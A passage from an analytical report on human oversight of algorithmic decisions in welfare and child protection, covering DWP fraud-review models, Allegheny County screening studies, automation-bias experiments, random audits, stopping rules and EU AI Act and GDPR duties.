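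Some claimants also lose money during a review. A policy officer at the charity Z2K told Big Issue that suspensions by the review team can last for months and can be devastating, whether a person or a machine is responsible. The department also used to put Universal Credit claims on hold when its software flagged them, but stopped doing so routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Under the old practice, officials decided whether a delay was justified only after the payment had been held up.

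In other systems, the score determines how much proof a person must provide. Big Brother Watch describes councils that accept copies of documents from benefit applicants with low risk scores but require originals from those with high scores, who may also get phone calls or home visits. Officials still make the final decision, but some applicants have to do much more to get the same result.

A review can harm a claimant even if the final decision is right. A disabled woman told Disability News Service that the department had repeatedly reviewed her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts (*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). One account can't show how common such harm is, and there is little systematic evidence so far. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson describe *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026),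 which draws on interviews with 22 claimants, as the first empirical study of the reviews.

The 21% figure also supports better selection. Suppose the department reviews 1 million claims a year, slightly fewer than the number the lab reports. It finds 210,000 errors, and the other 790,000 reviews find nothing wrong. If a model doubled the success rate to 42%, the department could find the same number of errors with 500,000 reviews and spare 500,000 people a needless one. But if it kept reviewing 1 million claims, it would find 420,000 errors and still review 580,000 people needlessly, so honest claimants would benefit much less. Ministers and managers decide which of these happens.

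Reviewers cannot make that choice, and they may not notice if the model starts selecting the wrong people. If it began to pick out couriers, each reviewer could correctly clear every courier she saw, but the couriers would still have spent weeks proving that they had done nothing wrong.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how independently reviewers decide. DWP told MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests for advances that its earlier model had flagged as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million over three years. Outsiders can infer little about independence from the number of rejections without knowing how many flagged requests staff approved.

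Choosing a claim for review is a decision because it imposes a burden on the claimant, though the department is right that it differs from deciding whether someone is entitled to benefit. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the head of Universal Credit defended unequal selection by saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". Any useful selection has to treat some claims as riskier than others, but that doesn't justify selecting a group more often when the flags against it are less often right, as the department found with older claimants.

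The lab has asked the department to review nobody more than once a year, explain better why it is reviewing someone, and demand less paperwork at short notice. The limits on frequency and paperwork would reduce the burden however well the model works. Explanations are harder, because the department says some of its criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system. It could tell claimants which part of their claim is in question and show the full criteria to an independent auditor. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, has called for departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

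### Which decisions need which form of control

The case for a human decision is strongest when an agency is about to refuse, suspend, reduce or reclaim a benefit. It is equally strong when a decision calls for judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline. In both cases, an official should look into the facts and hear from the claimant before the agency acts. Any appeal should be heard by someone who did not make the original decision and who has the power to consider new evidence.

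Software can approve claims without an official looking at each one if the rule is clear and the records are up to date. Staff should still check a random sample, since mistaken approvals can leave people in debt.

When a system selects claims for review, a supervisor who can stop the system matters more than an official who approves each flag. The supervisor needs findings from randomly chosen claims as well as flagged ones, broken down by group. Payments should normally continue during the review, because otherwise people lose money just by being selected.

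Models that select people for help need less human control. The department has another model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. A wrong flag probably means an unnecessary call from a caseworker, but supervisors should still check whether the model overlooks some families.

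Elected representatives should decide whether an agency may profile people for suspicion at all before it spends years building a system. Error rates can inform that decision, but they aren't enough to determine whether the practice is acceptable. The representatives should also ask how many officials the system will need. If the agency can't pay for enough officials to investigate each case before it refuses or suspends a benefit, it should limit the software to approving claims.

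## Whether human overseers catch the errors

Evidence is mixed on whether officials notice when a system is wrong. Many experiments have found people following bad advice or rejecting good advice. But child protection staff in one American county often investigated high-risk reports even when a software fault showed them a low score.

### The case against relying on overseers

The 41 policy documents that Green surveyed take three approaches to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that officials can overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

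Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and he concludes from the research that they usually can't.

Part of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence. In the invented benefit agency, an official might stop a courier's payment because the model flagged the claim, even though a payslip in the file explains the irregular earnings. She might also overlook an obviously overstated rent because the model didn't flag it.

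In practice, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, in Green's view. They frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

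The usual remedies, explanations and training, also have limits. In several experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The task itself is also mismatched to the people doing it, since agencies adopt algorithms to predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

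A judge who detains someone against an algorithm's recommendation may be predicting badly, but may also be weighing something the algorithm leaves out. Green himself notes that risk scores omit considerations that judges must balance. The racial differences are harder to justify this way.

Two cases illustrate Green's worry that a promise of oversight makes weak systems easier to adopt. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court needed evidence that judges' discretion corrects its errors. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise,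 but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limitations.

### What agencies would have to show first

In Green's proposed written justification, an agency would first have to show that the system doesn't cross a "red line", meaning a use that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. He puts police facial recognition in this category.

The agency would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to public scrutiny, and the standard rises with the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm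 unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

If people would be working with an algorithm, the agency would have to test how the two perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green also wants public approval, which could follow the procedure in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

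Such a procedure would have brought Smart Check before Amsterdam's council years earlier. It would also require the agency to prove that oversight works, which seems right given how often agencies offer oversight as a safeguard without testing it. But if oversight is presumed to fail until someone proves otherwise, a lot depends on how strong the evidence in its favour is.

### Wrong scores in a child protection office

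The best-known favourable evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool's models predict whether the county will place a child in foster care and whether someone will report the child again. Staff see a single score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

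For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores the tool showed were wrong, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that staff were legally required to investigate.

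Staff changed their behaviour after the tool arrived but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterwards. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

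The correct score is only a prediction, so staff who agreed with it were not necessarily right. The investigation results are better evidence. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers who visited the family offered services in more than half of the cases where the score had been too low, and in 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high. The difference appeared only in the highest band, where they investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory label and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. They therefore still followed most of the mistaken labels, though some of those investigations were probably justified for other reasons. This part of the result is less encouraging for welfare agencies, because an overly high score is what sends an honest claimant to a benefit review.

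Which kind of error people correct more often may depend on which mistake they fear more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland in which judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. A child protection worker who ignores a high score risks leaving a child in danger. A benefits official who ignores a fraud warning may expect more trouble than one who investigates needlessly.

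The study examined past events that were not planned as an experiment, so the researchers could not vary the conditions to find out why staff did well. They think one reason was that staff had access to the original call and the county's full records, which still contained the correct history. They also suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Staff could therefore use the records to correct individual decisions without realising that the tool was faulty.

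### Racial disparity in the same county

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared decisions by Allegheny County staff using the tool with those the tool would have made alone, and also drew on observations of staff and interviews with them. It reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points when staff used the tool, and would have been 20 points if the tool had decided alone.

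The county then sent the researchers corrected data, which reduced the number of children in the analysis from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The last row below comes from their count of children at each risk level:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
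|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison with the tool alone is hypothetical, since the county has always left the final decision to staff. It also depends on the threshold. Investigating every case that scored 15 or more would have covered 58% of children, more than staff investigated in either group. But the threshold can't explain the whole difference, because investigating only mandatory reports would have covered far fewer children than staff did and still produced a larger gap.

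The table also shows that the gap was almost as small before the tool arrived, so the staff mostly kept the tool from adding disparity and did little to reduce what was already there. Rittenhouse (2026) is more favourable to the tool itself, finding that its introduction reduced racial disparities both in screening and in the rate at which the county removed children from their homes. These findings are compatible with staff doing better than the tool alone, but the size of the tool's own effect is uncertain.

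A smaller gap isn't automatically fairer either, since Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a real difference in need could justify investigating one group more often. The corrected data also reversed their comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the new one, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers no longer conclude that either is more accurate, partly because the decision to investigate affects the outcomes the tool predicts.

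The interviews give some idea of how staff disagreed with the scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation. A fixed model can discount an old record in this way only if its developers gave it the record's date and it learned from the training data that a record's age matters.

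### A trial with real caseworkers

The strongest recent evidence is a randomised trial, which avoids comparing different periods. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, updated February 2026) studied 4,681 reports to a child protection agency in another American county. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

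Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation didn't change, so the improvement presumably came from investigating different families. Hospital records are a useful measure because, unlike foster care placements, they don't depend directly on what the agency decides.

The improvement was concentrated in complex cases and did not come from investigating more children with high scores. Notes from the workers' meetings suggest that the score led them to focus on things it didn't include, such as changes in a family's circumstances. Workers with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the wider reductions in disparities between groups were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

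The trial mainly tested whether a score helps workers, rather than whether workers correct its errors. Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have performed. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, in both efficiency and equity. That conclusion is less certain than the trial's main result because it relies on assumptions about families the algorithm would have treated differently.

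### Experiments with contradictory and biased advice

In experiments, researchers can control what is wrong with the advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This is a narrow test, because people who trusted both kinds of advice too much would also show no difference.

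In their second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed the advice more when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no difference.

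A repeat of the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Officials may be more careful than the public, or the scandal may have made them unusually alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if that applicant had done well, either at adding numbers or at repaying money in a trust game.

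About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

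Professionals in both groups often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the models rated one applicant much higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice. But their results show that advice people often reject can still push many decisions in one direction. An agency that measured only how often staff disagreed with a model might wrongly conclude that the model's bias had no effect.

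A later American experiment found much stronger effects. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington showed 528 people simulated AI recommendations for 16 jobs, and the participants' choices reflected the racial bias in the recommendations. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* appears to describe the same experiment. It adds that even people who rated the AI as poor changed their decisions by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions, so distrust isn't enough to protect people from biased advice.

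### What the averages measure

The Allegheny studies and the hiring experiments might each be exceptions, so averages over many experiments are useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 100 experimental studies. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average result of one group − average result of the other) / standard deviation

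People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when people were stronger than the AI to begin with, and worse when the AI was stronger.

Most of those systems were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report similar results for newer systems, including the language models that caseworkers might consult. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers for the study. People with generative AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents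 may remain.

The newer analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to an official who asks a chatbot about a rule than to one who reviews flagged claims. It also finds that people gained more from AI that explained its output. This finding and the studies Green cites can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. If an AI is usually right, explanations that make people rely on it more will raise their average performance but also make its occasional errors more convincing.

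For a public agency, the better performer is also an awkward benchmark because whether the model or the officials perform better can change. A model may outperform officials in its first year and do worse than them after conditions shift. An agency that removed its officials because of the model's early results would then have no one to fall back on.

### When overrides do more good than harm

How often a model is wrong affects whether human review improves its decisions, even if the official's skill stays the same. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the official overturns a share *s* of the wrong ones and a share *u* of the right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors if

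s × e > u × (1 − e)

Suppose she overturns 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Per 100 recommendations | Wrong before review | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a shift | 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| After a shift | 30 | 18 | 7 | 19 |

Before the shift, the reviewer more than doubles the number of errors, and only about a quarter of her overrides are right. After the shift, her review removes more than a third of the errors. Her review leaves the number of errors unchanged when about 14% of recommendations are wrong.

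Evidence that most overrides are mistaken therefore doesn't prove that people can't recognise errors. This official is six times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. Most of her overrides are still mistaken at first because far more recommendations are right than wrong.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongly refused claim does five times as much harm as a needless override, her review is worthwhile once about 3% of recommendations are wrong. The calculation also assumes that she still catches 60% of the wrong recommendations after the shift, but she may catch fewer if the new errors are harder to spot.

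### Conditions that help people notice errors

Differences in overseers' access to independent information probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Allegheny's staff could compare the score with the original call and with records that were still correct. HMRC's payroll check also gave staff a second source, which let them clear thousands of Child Benefit claimants. The professionals in the European experiment saw only the facts the models used, so they had little to check the advice against.

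But people don't always look at the information they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where people could in principle check the facts. Algorithm aversion appears more in forecasting, where that isn't possible. Benefit reviews are usually closer to diagnosis, so officials may be tempted to rely on the flag even when they could establish the facts with a telephone call.

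Checking takes time and effort, and earlier research links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance. The workers in the randomised trial had only minutes for each report and still did well, perhaps because one person looked up records while another took notes. None of the studies described here varied the time per case, so an agency can't use them to work out how many minutes an official needs.

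Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals they interviewed wanted to know whether their decisions had been right and when they should override the AI. Other research shows that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. A shift often produces the same mistake many times, so officials have a good chance of noticing it if they learn how their cases turn out. They have little chance if, for example, they refuse couriers' claims and never hear about the successful appeals.

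People also need to be free to disagree, but formal permission isn't enough. Allegheny's staff did not investigate about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though they had to ask a supervisor before skipping one. According to Cheng and colleagues, caseworkers made their own recommendation before running the tool. Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions when they formed their own judgement first. The European professionals could choose whichever applicant they liked, but in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

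Experience may matter as much as any of these. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's staff had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. If not, oversight will weaken over the same years that a fixed model is likely to become outdated.

### Errors caused by a shift

None of these studies isolates errors caused by distribution shift. In the hiring experiments, the advice was biased from the start. The teacher experiments used contradictory advice that the researchers had written, and the randomised trial did not introduce errors.

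The Allegheny fault is the closest to the couriers' case, but it put wrong information into the tool while the county's records still held the correct information. The couriers' records are accurate, and the error comes from out-of-date parameters. An official who compares a courier's score with his file sees irregular earnings in both, so she has no reason to suspect an error unless she asks how his employer pays him.

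Allegheny's tool may also have been affected by shift, since its developers trained it on reports from 2010 to 2014 and the county began using it in 2016. Comparing the shown and correct scores could not reveal this, because both came from the same parameters and any outdated pattern would affect them equally.

The workers in the randomised trial paid attention to changes in families' lives, which is closer to what officials would need to do after a shift. Still, it is easier to notice that one family's situation has changed than that a whole kind of record no longer means what it used to.

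An agency could test whether overseers catch the errors as part of the evidence Green wants before a system goes live. It could take claims from the months after a past change in the law or in working patterns, score them with a model trained before the change, and give the scored claims to its own officials. Members of the public would be a poor substitute, because they don't know the rules or the local employers.

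The agency should then measure how many of the wrong flags officials clear, and whether any official reports that the same kind of claim keeps being flagged wrongly. Allegheny's staff often overrode individual errors, apparently without discovering that the tool was faulty.

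## Safeguards and legal duties that give oversight effect

When officials correct errors one at a time, the fault that causes them can remain. Someone has to notice the pattern and have the power to act on it, and officials need enough time to establish the facts of each case. An agency can arrange most of this itself, and the law increasingly requires some of it.

### What a random audit can detect

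Officials who review flagged claims never see the claims that the model lets through. In a random audit, they investigate a sample of those unflagged claims as thoroughly as if the model had flagged them. Suppose the benefit agency audits 400 and finds that 20 are incorrect, an error rate of 5%. For an error rate *p* in a random sample of *n* claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

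If an audit of 400 unflagged claims found that 5% were incorrect, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. When the developers tested the benefit-review model, only 1.2% of unflagged claims were incorrect, so the audit would be strong evidence that the model now misses far more incorrect claims.

The same audit could not distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%. Halving the margin of error would require 1,600 claims, four times as many. Error rates are even harder to estimate for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of unflagged claims would contribute about 20 of the 400, so each error found would change its estimated rate by 5 percentage points. The agency can sample such groups more heavily and then weight the results to match each group's actual share of claims.

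Comparing groups by ethnicity or health requires sensitive data, which European law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lets agencies that use high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions, such as deleting the data afterwards, but the amendment does not oblige them to look for bias.

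### How long a review takes

In the earlier example of a rule change, the benefit-review model flags 1,490 claims a month. If each review takes 30 minutes, the agency needs 745 hours a month, or five staff with 150 hours each. Auditing 400 unflagged claims at the same pace takes another 200 hours. Thirty minutes is optimistic, since the earlier estimates allowed an hour per claim. At five minutes per claim, one person could review all the flagged claims in 124 hours.

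In five minutes, an official can open the file, read why the system flagged the claim, compare a declared figure with a register entry and write a one-line explanation. That is enough time to catch a mistake visible in the file, such as a wage that belongs to someone else with the same name. But she doesn't have time to wait for a payslip, question an employer properly or give the claimant a hearing, so she couldn't find out why a courier's earnings are irregular.

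A short review can therefore justify clearing a claim, but not refusing one. The agency could give every flagged claim five minutes and allow another 30 minutes for those the official can't clear. If the official cleared 40% of claims in the first five minutes, the queue would take about 571 hours, which would need four staff instead of five. The child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial also had only minutes per report, but they were deciding which families to investigate, not what an investigation had found.

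If an agency can afford only two reviewers, raising the model's threshold for flagging claims is better than giving each claim 12 minutes. If the model flags about 600 claims a month, the reviewers can spend 30 minutes on each. More incorrect claims would get through, but fewer honest claimants would face a hurried decision.

### Stopping a model and working without it

A stopping rule states in advance which result will pause the model and who must pause it. For the benefit-review model, the stopping rule might be to pause if fewer than 30% of a month's flags prove right. The rule change cut that share from 38% to 21%. With 1,490 findings, chance would rarely move a share of 38% by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the drop to 21% would trigger the stopping rule but ordinary variation would not. Without a stopping rule, managers have to choose a limit while the system is failing and they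 are under pressure to keep it running.

But a model whose precision has fallen can still do better than random selection. After the rule change, the model flags 1,490 claims, finding 320 incorrect ones and sending 1,170 honest claimants to review. Choosing the same number at random would find about 60 incorrect claims and send 1,430 honest claimants to review. However, the model's wrong flags fall on the same kind of claimant every month, while random selection spreads the burden. The agency should therefore decide in advance what will replace the model, and whether to pause it for everyone or only for the claims that the new rule affects.

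Staff also need practice working without the AI system. For a week every few months, one office could use the fallback method to choose which claims to check. It would probably find fewer errors that week, but its staff would keep their skills and the agency would learn how the fallback performs. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes a clear response plan as important but often overlooked. A plan that staff have never tried may depend on people who have left or a database that no longer works.

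An expiry date prompts a review even when a failure has triggered no alarm. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes sunset clauses for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Permission to use such a system would lapse on a fixed date, which would shift the burden of proof from its critics, who usually carry it, to its supporters. The date can't be timed to when a model starts to fail, because models don't all decline at the same rate and a law might change the week after a renewal. Expiry also helps only if renewal requires new evidence, such as a fresh audit, and not just a signature on last year's assessment.

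Staged rollout limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone finds it. If the agency starts with a tenth of its claims, the outdated model produces 117 wrong flags a month instead of 1,170. If findings take three months to arrive, about 350 honest claimants go to review before then instead of 3,500. A tenth of claims still produces 149 flags a month, which is enough to distinguish a precision of 21% from one of 38%, though not to compare small groups. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks in small batches for a similar reason.

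Later updates need the same caution, even when they look like improvements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital that links four AI systems. One estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthesia and set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the surgical risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward alarms may then get worse, because the same score now means a different level of risk. A benefit agency that feeds a learned score into hand-written payment rules could have the same problem.

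### What claimants and senior officials add

Notifying claimants lets them give reviewers facts that no record contains. A courier, for example, could mention their daily pay. A useful notice identifies which part of the claim is in doubt and what evidence would settle it, and it leaves time to reply before payments stop. During that time, ineligible people may receive another payment that the agency then has to recover. An agency might reasonably stop payments before the claimant replies if it has strong evidence of organised fraud, but a model's score alone isn't strong evidence.

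Reviewers can also learn from appeals if they are told the results. An appeals officer who reverses a decision should record the reason and send it to the original reviewer and the supervisor. They could then recognise ten successful appeals by couriers as a pattern instead of treating each as an exception. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that individual members of the public should not carry the burden of recognising and challenging faulty systems. That is a good reason to have random audits as well, since many people never appeal.

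One senior official should receive the audit results, the appeal outcomes and the reviewers' reports together. The British toolkit recommends that, ideally, an identifiable "AI governance officer" lead the team that manages a system's risks. It makes this officer responsible for processes and policies, while senior leaders decide how much risk to accept. This may give the officer too little authority for a benefit system, because an official who can change policy but can't pause the model or pay for more reviewers can do little when something goes wrong.

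### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The wording leaves room for a supplier to argue that a model that only selects claims for review doesn't evaluate eligibility, though that argument seems weak when the model estimates whether a claim is wrong. The Act probably doesn't cover systems that only apply rules written by people, so it would have done little about a scheme like Robodebt.

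*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness doesn't make someone resist a bias, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. It specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even that rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

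The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the list does not include time. A lawyer could argue that support includes enough time, but an agency that gave well-trained officials five minutes per claim could also argue that it complied, especially as the article leaves the agency free to organise its own resources.

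Article 26 also requires the agency to monitor the system. If the agency has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article doesn't set a threshold for suspension, so an agency without its own stopping rule can keep debating whether it has enough reason to act. The agency must also keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum is short for benefits cases, because if a review takes three months and an appeal another four, the log could be deleted before the hearing.

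Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but it doesn't say they must do so before payments stop. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

Before first using a listed system, most public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must also state how long they intend to use the system, which would be a natural place to set an expiry date. They notify the authority of the results but don't need its approval. They must update the assessment when they consider that something has changed, but in the couriers' case nobody at the agency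 knew of any change.

The 2026 amendment lets public bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessments. It also weakens the Act's general training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter wording on overseers in Articles 14 and 26 is unchanged.

### Whether older systems gain by staying unchanged

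The EU had planned to apply these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For listed uses, including benefits, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems already on the market or in service by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, while private companies' systems have no final date.

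Suppose the agency puts the benefit-review model into service in November 2027, and the couriers switch to daily pay the following spring. The agency has until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties if it leaves the model alone, but if it retrains the model and the retraining counts as a significant change, the supplier must meet them at once. The exemption therefore rewards leaving a failing model unchanged for up to 32 months.

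The strength of the incentive depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act exempts changes planned in advance in a system's conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements), but this may not help an older system, which may never have had such an assessment. CERRE leaves open whether routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind is a substantial modification, and raises the same question about merely lowering a cut-off score. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

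Under the amendment's recitals, a supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the deadline can also keep supplying other units of the same type and model under the exemption, provided the design stays unchanged. A supplier could sell one city's model to a second city in 2029. If rents and wage reporting differ there, the model might need retraining to work properly, but retraining could end the exemption.

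The incentive is limited because the exemption depends on the system's design. An agency can correct case records, hire reviewers, audit unflagged claims, give claimants notice or switch the model off without changing that design. Data protection law and the AI Act's prohibitions also apply to older systems. Agencies will have to meet the duties by 2030 anyway, so some that want to retrain may prefer to do both together.

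Still, the rule discourages retraining, which is the only way to fix some failures. The guidelines could help by treating retraining as insignificant if the inputs and purpose stay the same and a documented test shows that errors have not increased for any major group. Exempting all retraining would go too far, because a retrained model can be much worse than the old one.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

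Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whether by hand-written rules or a trained model, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Public agencies are more likely to rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

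In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union limited when a person's signature can exempt a process from the rules on "solely" automated decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

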